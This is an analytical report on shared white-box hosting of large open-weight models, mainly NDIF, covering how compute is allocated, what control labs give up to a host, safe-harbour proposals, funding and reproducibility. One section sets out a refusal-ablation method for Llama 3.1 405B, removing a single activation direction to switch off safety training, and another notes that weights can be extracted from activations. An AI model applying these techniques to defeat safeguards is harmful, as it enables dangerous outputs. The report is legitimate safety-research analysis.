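Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that one copy of Llama 3.1 405B can supply 511 hours of computation a month, or 70% of the hours in a month. Ninety small labs each need 2 hours, and ten large labs each need 60. Together they need 780 hours.

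| Rule | Each small lab gets | Each large lab gets | Hours left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1.3 hours | 39 hours | 0 |
| Equal quotas | 2 hours | 5.1 hours | 280 |
| Equal quotas, leftovers passed on | 2 hours | 33 hours | 0 |
| Peer review of whole projects | 2 hours or none | 60 hours or none | Depends on the panel |

When a first-come, first-served queue is always full, each lab's share of the computation is proportional to the work it submits. A large lab that submits 30 times as much work as a small one therefore gets 30 times as much computation, even though every job is treated equally. This favours labs with automated scripts and plenty of staff to write them. It also rewards labs for submitting jobs early, before they have thought much about whether they need them. NDIF's documented design is a simple first-come, first-served queue, and researchers can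 get a key without submitting a proposal.

Equal quotas protect the small labs, but they waste more than half of the host's capacity in this example, because the small labs don't use their full share. The host can avoid this by passing unused time on. If lab *i* asks for *d*ᵢ hours, it receives

hours for lab *i* = min(*d*ᵢ, *q*)

where the host raises the limit *q* until it has given out all 511 hours. Here *q* comes to 33.1. Computer scientists call this max-min fairness, since no lab can gain an hour except at the expense of one that has no more than it does. It would be a better default than a plain queue. The host would need to prevent a large lab from registering ten students as ten separate labs, though, which is easy to do and hard to detect.

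Peer review lets a panel judge the quality of an experiment and give a promising project all 60 hours it needs, when 33 might leave it unfinished. But applications take time, and Allen and Taufer argue that this burden falls most heavily on researchers with large teaching loads and little administrative support. At the AWS price of $47.76 an hour, two hours on an eight-GPU server cost about $96. If the proposal takes two days of a researcher's time at $500 a day, applying costs about ten times as much as the computing. A short review is easier to justify for 60 hours, which cost nearly $2,900.

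ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on US research computers, approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. A shared host could similarly let anyone use a few hours a month and ask for a proposal only from those who want more.

Some users need the host at a particular time. Suppose a class of 30 students is at a college like the one in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey whose only GPUs were four gaming cards in a desktop computer, and each student makes ten runs of 2.4 seconds. The class needs 12 minutes of computation, but in an ordinary queue, one long job from another lab could use up most of the lesson. Reserving the host for an hour prevents this, but leaves it idle for 48 minutes if nobody else may use it. Giving the students priority during that hour, while other jobs fill the gaps, works nearly as well and wastes much less time. Reservations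 mainly help people who can plan ahead, such as teachers and workshop organisers.

None of these rules depends on what a lab could do without the host. Suppose five of the ten large labs have their own servers that can run Llama 3.1 405B. Under equal treatment, they get as much time as the five that have none. The 90 small labs (assuming none has such a server) and the five large labs without one need 480 hours in total. If the host served these labs first, they could all finish their work, and 31 hours would remain for the five large labs with their own servers.

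Allocation by need would therefore widen access far more than equal quotas, but it depends on information that labs have a reason to withhold. A lab could fail to report a new server, and a host with a small staff could hardly inspect machine rooms. Need also varies with the experiment. The lab with four 48 GB GPUs has a stronger claim to time on the 405B model than on the 8B model, which a student with a laptop can't run at full precision. The host could ask each lab once for the largest model it can load, then give its jobs lower priority on any model below that size. Some labs would understate their hardware, but they would gain only an earlier place in the queue for models they could already run.

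## What control do researchers hand to the host?

A lab that runs its experiments on a shared host gives the host at least partial control over five parts of the lab's independence: which models it can study, which experiments it can run, who can see the work before publication, when the work runs, and whether the service will exist next year. This control matters little for a study of how a model keeps track of names, because nobody stands to lose from the result, but it matters much more when a lab studies a weakness that the model's developer would rather not see published.

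Suppose the lab with the patching experiment moves on to such a question. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in many open-weight models. The lab wants to know whether this is also true of Llama 3.1 405B. It averages the activations at one layer over a few hundred harmful requests, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and scales the difference to a vector *r* of length 1. In later runs it removes that direction from every activation vector *h*:

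*h* without refusal = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

If the model then answers requests that it normally refuses, anyone who holds the weights can switch off much of its safety training with a few lines of code. This finding would be important, and unwelcome to Meta. The experiment also makes the model write dangerous text, which a host may not want on its servers.

### The refusal experiment on NDIF

NDIF hosts Llama 3.1 405B, so a lab can experiment on it there, but each user also needs Meta's permission. A lab with its own copy needs permission only once. If Meta stopped granting permission, a lab that had already downloaded the weights could keep working, but a new student in a lab that relied on NDIF could not start.

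The host also determines which models researchers can study on its service. A lab with private copies can compare Llama with Mistral Large 4, which NDIF may not be free to offer. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the tools and models available to researchers can shape their priorities. A free host with a short list probably shapes them too, since labs will tend to study whatever is already loaded.

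It is less clear whether NDIF would allow the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use transparent access to exploit a model's vulnerabilities, and urge "monitoring" of their tools. NDIF lists no forbidden experiments in its FAQ or sign-up instructions. It would probably allow the refusal experiment, but the lab has no written assurance that NDIF won't object to hundreds of requests about weapons. With a private copy, the lab still has to follow Meta's licence and its university's rules, but no host can stop the run halfway.

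The lab also has little control over who sees its work. Encryption can protect an experiment on its way to the server, but NDIF has to read the code and prompts to run them, and it stores the results. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote their paper, the New England Research Cloud hosted NDIF's web front end and NCSA supplied the GPUs, so administrators at more than one institution may have the technical means to see what the lab is testing.

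NDIF doesn't explain in its FAQ or sign-up instructions what it logs, how long it keeps submitted code and results, or who may read them. Some other hosts publish such rules. The National Research Platform (NRP) uses logged information for administration, operations, accounting, monitoring and security, and may share it with cooperating organisations for the same purposes. Users can't have their records deleted early. A lab with unpublished results would want to know whether these records include its prompts. DeepInfra, which sells access to AI models, sets a stricter general rule in its *Privacy Policy*. It promises not to store, sell or train on the data customers send and receive.

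Like Meta, David Bau's group at Northeastern, which runs NDIF, could benefit from an early look at the lab's work. The group does interpretability research itself, so it may compete with some of its users for the same discoveries. There is no sign that anyone has abused this position, and scientists who run telescopes or gene databases for their colleagues face the same conflict. NDIF could resolve most of the conflict by separating server administration from the group's own research and recording who opens which request.

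The timing of the experiment rarely matters, except near a deadline. Authors often have only a week or two to answer conference reviewers' objections. If a reviewer asks for the refusal test at ten more layers, the lab needs Llama 3.1 405B during those days, but another lab may be using NDIF's one large server for DeepSeek R1. NDIF promises no minimum availability in its sign-up instructions. A lab with about $1,150 could instead rent a server for a day at the AWS price.

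### Public, commercial and developer-run hosts

How much a lab risks by giving up this control depends on the interests of whoever runs the host.

| Host | Who pays | Stake in the refusal result | Main risk for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public host, such as NDIF | Taxpayers | Small | The funding ends |
| Commercial third party | Customers and investors | Small | The company drops the model or treats the experiment as misuse |
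| The model's developer | The developer | Large | The developer restricts research that could harm it |

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed a network of several hosts, some of them "disinterested third parties", with the NSF-funded service as the first neutral one. One of his reasons was that a company adapting a large model for its own product doesn't want to show its data and methods to the model's developer, which may be a competitor. A safety lab has a similar problem because the developer would want to protect its own reputation.

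A public host depends on a government, even if it has no stake in any model. When NSF announced the NDIF grant, Eleni Miltsakaki, its programme director for the project, linked the grant to the goals of the White House's executive order on safe AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. HigherGov still listed the award as ongoing that August, but the official reasons for funding a host can change before a research project ends.

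A commercial third-party host has no reason to care whether Llama's refusals are fragile. It would find it hard to tell a lab's hundreds of requests for dangerous information from a criminal's, and closing the account is the easiest response. It also has little incentive to keep an old model loaded for a dozen researchers.

Critical safety research is hardest to do when the model's developer is the host, because the developer controls access and is also harmed by a bad result. It writes the acceptable-use rules, so it can classify the refusal experiment as abuse. It can also see the experiment before the public does and change the model before the paper appears. A quick fix is good for users, but the lab may then be unable to demonstrate the flaw. If the developer closes the lab's account, outsiders can't easily tell whether it wanted to prevent misuse or criticism. A lab that expects trouble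 may also choose a less contentious topic from the start.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

This argument comes from research on commercial AI services, most of which are black boxes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. They knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

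Other effects are harder to see. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to find out what happens to others before they begin, and some choose less sensitive topics or share results only with people they know. This evidence is informal and comes from discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The artist, Reid Southen, is also one of the authors, and the paper withholds details of most other suspensions to protect the people involved. But the sample could understate the problem, because it leaves out researchers who gave up on safety work.

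Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to penalise their accounts and offers an independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process. The legal promise matters because US companies can sue people for unauthorised access to a computer. The developer also must not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

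If Meta hosted Llama under these two promises, the lab could run the refusal experiment without fear of a lawsuit or a closed account. It would still have to report the flaw promptly, and might have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Meta could still watch the experiment and change the model. White-box access makes the monitoring worse, because Meta can see from the code which explanation the lab is testing as well as which prompts it uses.

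In early 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope of these phrases unclear. Developers revise their terms often, so a lab should read the current version before it starts.

A private copy avoids much of the problem. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama models are popular for such tests because researchers can download the weights and work locally, without an account that the developer could close.

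### When Twitter ended free access

Longpre and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat the history of social media platforms, which used their terms of service to limit research even on public posts. A platform can also withdraw access it once offered, as Twitter did. From January 2021, Twitter let approved academics retrieve up to 10 million posts a month for free, including from its full archive. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access. Large-scale access then reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month, far more than most research groups could pay.

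Some researchers abandoned their projects, while others carried on with posts they had already collected or moved to different platforms. Long-running studies could no longer collect new data on the same scale.

NDIF's users also rely on a free service that somebody else could end, but they would lose less. Only Twitter had the full archive, which grew every second, whereas the weights of Llama 3.1 405B are a fixed set of files that many people have copied. If NDIF closed, a lab could download them and continue on a rented server, for about $1,700 a month if it worked one day a week. Labs without a computing budget might have to stop, but the model would remain available to everyone else. The Twitter comparison fits a closed model on its developer's servers much better, because nobody else could offer a replacement.

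### What happens to NDIF after April 2028?

NDIF's award ends on 30 April 2028. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 and takes five years will finish more than three years after that date.

NSF commits the money in instalments. HigherGov lists an initial $1.6 million and no non-federal funding. By August 2025, NSF had committed 69% of the $9 million, which would last until about the end of January 2027 if spent at an even rate. NSF may well have committed more since.

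Further instalments depend on NSF's budget. For the 2026 financial year, the US administration asked Congress to cut it by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a future Congress might not. NSF also funds the supercomputers at NCSA, so a deep cut could affect both NDIF's staff and its machines. NDIF has already moved its computing from DeltaAI to Delta, which suggests that it could move again. But NCSA runs both systems, so NDIF still depends on one centre and one funder.

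NDIF publishes the names of its funder, team and computing supplier, but its project description includes no plan for after the award. NSF could renew the grant. The permanent service that NSF is building from the NAIRR pilot would also be a suitable host, since NAIRR already supports NDIF. Until NSF or another funder commits to one of these options, a lab planning experiments on NDIF for the summer of 2028 should have an alternative.

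### Private copies also depend on others

A lab with a private copy depends on the developer's licence, and usually on a cloud provider or a computing centre. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could revoke the right to use even an open-weight model such as Llama 2. Under its licence, a user could lose access by relying on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Meta can't delete files from a lab's disk, but few universities would let their researchers ignore a revoked licence. Cloud providers can also close accounts, and price increases like those of about 38% at AWS can leave a lab unable to afford its server.

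Shared hosts and private copies have some dependencies in common. Labs usually download weights from Hugging Face, and NDIF relies on it to check users' permissions. Nvidia, which makes the GPUs in NDIF's servers and in most AI clusters, said in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. It would then also run the main public repository for models, which would give it influence over which models are easy to obtain and on what terms. Nvidia has little reason to turn researchers away, however, because their work creates demand for its GPUs.

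A lab can protect itself against some of these risks. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB and fit on a single hard disk, so a lab that keeps its own copy no longer needs Hugging Face to supply them. If one cloud provider raises its prices, the lab can rent similar GPUs from another. A user of NDIF has fewer alternatives because very few public hosts offer white-box access. Cloud providers also have rules on acceptable use, but unlike NDIF, they don't normally need to read a customer's experiment to run it.

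Private copies give a lab more independence, but mainly if it can pay for them. A lab with no GPUs and no budget doesn't give up any independence by joining NDIF, because it could not otherwise have studied Llama 3.1 405B.

### Safeguards for users of a shared host

A host can return some control to its users, and NDIF already does so in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it protects | At NDIF |
|---|---|---|
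| Open-source server code | Continuity | Yes |
| Portable experiments | Continuity and choice of model | Largely |
| Published admission rules | Equal treatment | Partly |
| User representation | A voice in the host's decisions | An advisory board |
| Notice before removing a model | Work in progress | No period stated in the FAQ |
| A policy on logs | Unpublished work | None in the FAQ |

Open code and portable experiments let researchers leave a host. NDIF's server software has an MIT licence, which lets anyone run and modify it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ndif-team/ndif*, a machine-made copy of the project's public description. The instructions explain how to set up a server for development, but NDIF manages the settings for its live service separately. A successor would therefore have working software but would still need to learn how to run it reliably for hundreds of people.

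A European pilot suggests that shared hosting is feasible. *eDIF* (2025) describes an NDIF-compatible cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from across Europe used it to run activation patching and other experiments on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The platform remained stable, but 16 users are a light load, and hosting Llama 3.1 405B would take far more memory.

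To move an experiment off NDIF, a researcher mainly has to remove the `remote=True` setting from the code, but the lab then needs enough GPUs to hold the model. Unless another host can take over, this portability is most useful to labs that already have those GPUs and therefore have the least need for NDIF.

Published admission rules protect labs against favouritism. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes, while some applicants without such contacts never received a reply. NDIF currently avoids this by offering a key to anyone who registers, although its FAQ describes a stricter rule. It would also help if NDIF published its grounds for closing an account and the name of someone outside the team who hears appeals.

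For models on a developer's own servers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or NAIRR should approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The company would no longer decide which individual researchers get access, but it could still choose only a few partners or leave out the most critical ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore want NAIRR to help select the partners.

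User representation is weaker at NDIF. NDIF reports that its 2025 advisory board has 11 members, all from US universities and supercomputing centres. None works for an AI developer, which supports NDIF's claim to neutrality, but one is an assistant director at NCSA, NDIF's computing supplier. No member comes from a foreign lab or an independent safety organisation. The board advises NDIF on strategy and community needs, but NDIF doesn't describe any power to overrule the team. A few seats elected by active users would give labs more influence at almost no cost.

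Giving notice before removing a model would also take little effort. Six months would give most labs time to submit a paper, answer its reviewers, and finish measurements that others may later want to repeat. A host may sometimes want to act faster. Bau lists automatic model updates among the advantages of central hosting because they allow a quick response to newly discovered risks. That makes sense for a commercial product, but an update halfway through the refusal experiment would replace the model the lab was studying. A research host should keep the old version available to approved labs, or at least announce the date of every change.

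For the refusal experiment, the most useful addition would be a short policy stating what NDIF logs, how long it keeps the logs and who can read them. Without one, the lab can reduce its exposure by developing the method on a private copy of Llama 3.1 8B and using NDIF only for the final test on the 405B model. NDIF would still receive the prompts and code, but only shortly before the lab is ready to publish.

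## Can an experiment run on a shared host be repeated later, by someone else?

While NDIF still offers Llama 3.1 405B and runs the same software, another lab can repeat a published experiment by sending the same code. This gets harder once NDIF upgrades its servers or retires the model. A repeat on the same host also can't show whether the host caused an error in the original result. How much these limits matter depends on what the second lab is trying to reproduce.

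The strictest standard for repeating an experiment requires every saved value to match to the last bit. A looser standard requires only that measurements agree within a stated error. A third requires another lab to reach the same conclusion on independent equipment, with its own copy of the weights and preferably its own code.

| Claim | What a repeat should produce |
|---|---|
| NDIF's copy of the model did not change between Monday and Friday | Identical numbers |
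| Patching layer 60 at the second "John" restores 0.80 of the gap | The same measurement, within stated error |
| Llama 3.1 405B works out the repeated name in its middle layers | The same conclusion on independent equipment |

Most interpretability papers make claims about how a model works, so independent confirmation matters most for them. Identical numbers mainly help with diagnosis, because if two runs should match exactly and don't, something in the set-up has changed.

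### What a shared host makes easier

A lab that repeats the patching experiment on its own has to duplicate the first lab's hardware and software environment, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as an obstacle to reproducing large experiments. On NDIF, both labs use the same weights, the same split and the same server software. The full sweep takes little more than an hour and is free for the second lab, so even a conference reviewer could run it.

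However, both labs also share the host's mistakes. Suppose a bug scrambled part of one layer's values whenever the server collected them from several GPUs. The second lab would get the same wrong result as the first. The labs would agree whether the host was right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it was right.

Such a bug could affect dozens of papers. But more people are likely to notice it on a popular host than on a private copy, and the host can fix it once for everyone. The host can warn the affected labs only if it has recorded which server version handled each request.

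### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Large models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

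- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

In the second line, 0.0016 and 0.0027 are each too small to move the total away from 1, but if they are added together first, their sum is just large enough to do so. The exact answer is 1.0043.

GPUs commonly reduce the problem by keeping running totals in a 32-bit format and rounding at the end. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes this practice. The order of addition still affects the last digits of the 32-bit total. If the total is close to a rounding boundary, those digits determine which 16-bit number the GPU stores and uses in the next layer.

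The order of the additions can depend on the batch size. Each layer computes many sums, each with thousands of terms. A large batch has enough sums to occupy all the GPU's cores, so a single core can add up a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals, which groups the same numbers differently.

On a host that batches requests from several users, the batch size depends on how busy the host is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt submitted twice can therefore get two different answers. Other users' prompts can affect the result in this way even though none of their data leaks into it.

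Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, or which of the GPU's parallel tasks finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, disputes this. Its test program repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical results down to the bit, but the result for one row changes when the program computes it alone instead of in a batch of 2,048. The cause matters for shared hosts because random timing would affect every user, whereas a host can control the batch size. The evidence favours batch size as the main cause, at least when a model is running and not training.

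### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The lab set the model to always output its most probable next token, so in theory all the answers should have been the same. Instead, it produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

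The lab then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, which the lab measured by having a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model write 1,000 short texts on one GPU.

| vLLM set-up | Time for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| Deterministic, first version | 55 seconds |
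| Deterministic, improved attention code | 42 seconds |

The improved version takes about 60% longer than standard vLLM, although Thinking Machines Lab made little effort to optimise it. Engineers have since looked for faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication can take up to 36.2 times as long as the standard kind, though the whole model slows down far less. CoRun pads every batch to a fixed shape. Most standard routines give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so the host can keep using them. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text quickly and then verifies it.

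Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models again always chose the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model and test | BF16 | 32-bit |
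|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point variation on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. The first model also reasons at length before it answers, so a small difference has thousands of tokens in which to grow. On the 500 problems of MATH500, both models varied by about one point.

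### Does this affect NDIF?

Other users probably don't affect an experiment's numerical results on NDIF currently, because its documented design runs each lab's requests separately. If NDIF starts batching requests from different labs together, the differences that Thinking Machines Lab measured could appear there too.

A lab can test whether other users affect its results by sending the same prompt 20 times at a quiet hour and 20 times at a busy one, and saving the activations from a late layer. If the activations are all bit-for-bit identical, other users are unlikely to be influencing the results. If they differ, the cause could be that the prompt was batched with other users' requests, or that NDIF ran some of the requests on different GPUs.

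Shared batches could have larger effects on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek R1. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check a provider's outputs, notes that the experts a token uses can depend on the other text in the batch. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts at a time. If other prompts fill an expert, a token that would have used it may be processed without it, which would change the result by much more than the last digit.

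Even without shared batches, a lab's own batch size can affect its results. If the first lab ran 32 prompts at once and the second runs them one at a time, their numbers may differ slightly even though nothing on the host has changed.

For the patching experiment, these differences are usually small because each run is a single pass and generates no text over which they could grow. They still limit how precisely the lab can measure the restored share. Suppose the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" are around 20. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the gap *d* is 3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second, one rounding step in one score changes the restored share by 0.125/6, or about 0.02. A difference of 0.01 between two layers is therefore too small to interpret.

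Rounding matters most when a patch restores about half of the gap, because "Mary" and "John" are then almost tied and a tiny difference can decide which name wins. The lab should therefore report the gap as well as the winning name.

The refusal experiment is more sensitive to rounding differences because the model writes whole answers. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers who have enough compute to sample several answers per question and report the average with error bars. They advise those who report a single run to use 32-bit arithmetic. Storing Llama 3.1 405B in 32 bits would take 1,620 GB, more than NDIF's largest server holds. Yuan and colleagues offer a patch for vLLM that needs less memory because it stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32.

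*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference altogether. That is too strong for work on internals, where exact repeats help to find bugs. But for a claim about how often the model refuses, the spread of many answers is more informative than a single reproducible one. If the model refuses 180 of 300 harmful requests, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so a second lab that counts 172 refusals has confirmed the result.

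### The same model on different hosts

Moving an experiment to another host can change more than the last digits of its results. One host may have rounded the model's weights to 8 bits or fewer. Another may use the wrong chat template, the set of special tokens that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hosts also run different versions of the serving software, with different default settings.

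In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin at Stanford tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. They collected many answers to the same prompts from each service and from Meta's original weights, then used a statistical test to check whether the two sets could have come from the same model. Eleven services failed. The test doesn't identify why a service's answers differ.

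In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave competition maths problems to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a range of hosts. Many of them scored about 93%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Microsoft traced the difference to its older version of vLLM, which ignored the instruction to use a high level of reasoning effort. A user of Azure would have wrongly concluded that the model was worse at maths.

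These were commercial text services, so the results don't show that NDIF or the European pilot eDIF has similar faults. But the same errors would affect white-box experiments, sometimes in ways that are harder to spot. If one host adds an extra token at the start of the prompt, every other token moves one position later. Code that patches position 10 then changes the wrong token, while code that patches the last position still works. A lab can catch this by saving the tokens the model received.

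### What changes over time

Even if a host keeps the same weights, upgrades can change the numerical results. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a way to verify what a remote provider has run, lists several possible causes, including the type of GPU, the version of Nvidia's CUDA software, the attention code and the split across GPUs. Batch-invariant routines don't solve this, because Thinking Machines Lab's guarantee covers only one type of GPU and one software version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims for bit-identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all calculations to one standard operation. Until hosts adopt something like this, a lab should expect measurements to agree approximately after an upgrade, but not bit for bit.

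Keeping old experiment code working is a bigger practical problem. Now that NDIF receives Python code instead of graphs, an experiment depends on the versions of Python and NNsight on both the user's machine and the server. A newer version may fail to run an old script, or may run it differently.

NNsight's documentation offers a likely example. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' patching code for Llama 3.1 8B refers to a layer's activations as `layer.output[0]`, because the layer returned a bundle with the activations as its first item. In the examples for version 0.8.4, NNsight treats the output of whole layers as the activations themselves, with no bundle around them. The `[0]` then selects the first prompt in the batch. The paper's patching line would stop with an error, since it refers to a dimension that no longer exists. But consider this simpler line:

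```
layer.output[0][:] = 0
```

The code used to set the layer's output to zero for every prompt. With the new format, it would zero the output only for the first prompt, without any warning. A test with a single prompt would not reveal the difference. The change may come from the Hugging Face library that defines the layers, so recording only the NNsight version isn't enough.

A host can also retire a model. The best-known case is Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, which researchers could use only through the company's API. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that access would end three days later. About 100 academic papers had used the model, according to the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. After protests, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access. But it never released the weights, so anyone who wanted to repeat those experiments still needed the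 company's permission and a working copy on its servers.

If NDIF stopped hosting Llama 3.1 405B, other labs could still get it as long as somebody kept the files. A developer can delete or replace a model on Hugging Face, so a later lab may have to use a copy from elsewhere and would need a way to check whether it is genuine.

### What a paper should record

If a paper gives the hash of each weight file, a later lab can check that a copy from any source matches the original. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash.

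The table shows what the lab might record for its patching sweep.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Llama 3.1 405B, version ID on Hugging Face, SHA-256 hash of each file |
| Precision | BF16 for weights and activations, no further rounding |
| Host and hardware | NDIF, dates of the runs, type and number of GPUs |
| Software | NNsight 0.8.4, with the versions of Python, PyTorch, CUDA and the Hugging Face library on laptop and server |
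| Experiment file | The full script, both prompts, their token lists and the patched positions |
| Seeds | None for patching; the seed for any random choice of prompts |
| Batch conditions | Both prompts in one batch, 15 tokens each, no padding, no other users' prompts |
| Controls | *d* for both unpatched prompts, before and after the sweep |
| Spot check | 60 random runs repeated on a private copy, with the largest difference in restored share |

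The lab can record most of this information within an hour. The Python Package Index, the public repository for Python software, lists a SHA-256 hash for every file in the NNsight 0.8.4 release and a signed record of who published it, so a later lab can confirm that it has installed the same version of the library.

The lab needs the host's help to fill in some entries. It can calculate the hashes of the files on Hugging Face, but only NDIF can confirm that it loaded those files. NDIF also knows the server's software versions and whether other users' prompts were in the same batch. It could return all of this automatically with every result, which would be more reliable than having each lab compile the record by hand. If the host provides no hash, the lab can publish the activations for a few standard prompts so that later users can compare them with their own.

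The spot check is the only item that tests the host itself. If an error affects at least 5% of the sweep's runs, a random sample of 60 has at least a 95% chance of including an affected run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Repeating those 60 runs takes about two and a half minutes once the model has loaded. The lab should also repeat the few runs its conclusion depends on, because a random sample will probably miss them. If the lab has to rent a server for a whole day, it might as well repeat the entire sweep.

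A lab that can't afford a server can run the same script on Llama 3.1 8B, once through NDIF and once on its own GPU. This should catch mistakes in the script, the template or the software versions, but not a fault that affects only the copy of the 405B model.

The lab should decide beforehand how much difference between the results to accept. It can measure the ordinary variation by repeating some runs on the host with different batch sizes. If the restored share varies by 0.02, a limit of 0.05 seems reasonable. If the private copy differs by more than that, the lab can compare the token lists and then the activations, layer by layer. Rounding differences tend to build up gradually through the network. A different template changes the activations from the first layer onwards, and a damaged part of the model causes a sudden jump in the difference at its layer.

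## Does keeping the weights with one host make research on them safer?

The surest check on a shared host is to repeat some runs on a private copy, which a lab can do only if it can get the weights. NDIF's director sees a risk in letting everyone have them. In his 2024 memo, Bau argues roughly as follows:

1. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, whatever people go on to do with the model.
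2. If the developer keeps the weights secret, independent researchers can't examine the model's internals, and society is poorly prepared for new kinds of problems.
3. A host can let researchers read and change the internals without giving them the weights.
4. The host can stop its users from copying the weights out piece by piece.

If all of this is true, a hosted model can be open to research and its developer can still withdraw it.

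Bau uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, as his example of weights that nobody can recall. People used it to make deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material, and by then there were too many copies for the company to do anything about it. His point about closed models was fair in 2024 but is now a little too strong, because some developers have since given access to a few outsiders of their choosing. NDIF has shown that a host can give white-box access without handing over weights, but not that a host can keep weights from leaking, since the models it serves are already public.

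### Structured access

The argument builds on *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which suggested that developers keep a model on their own servers and control how people use it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Shevlane argued that a developer can't release enough information for good uses without also releasing enough for harmful ones. Recipients can also pass the information on, and the developer can't take it back. A developer that runs the model as a service can change the rules later or close an account.

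Shevlane had already considered interpretability research. In one arrangement he describes, a researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. In another, approved researchers get deeper access and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He did not settle how deep the analysis could go before it revealed too much about the model.

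In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed 12 AI researchers to find out how much access researchers need. They concluded that interpretability needs the deepest access of the four fields they studied. But they left reading and changing a model's internals out of the core features they recommended for a "research API", because internals are sensitive and the methods were still immature. NNsight offers the features they left out, so their report supports Bau's general approach more than it supports white-box access to closed models.

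They also explain that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the weights approximately "without significant difficulty". Much of a model consists of layers that multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. Enough pairs of inputs and outputs determine that matrix, so a host that returns unlimited activations gradually reveals the weights.

### Open-weight and closed models

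Hosting an open-weight model does little for security. If NDIF declined to run the experiment that removes Llama 3.1 405B's refusals, anyone with the weights could rent a server for a day and run it themselves. A free host may even make misuse slightly easier for people without GPUs, although it can close the accounts of those who misuse the model.

Keeping the weights with one host could make research on a closed model much safer, because a published refusal direction would be useful only to people with white-box access, which the host could withdraw. But NDIF hosts no closed models. Bau presents the NSF-funded service as a pilot, with standards that commercial or regulatory hosts could adopt later.

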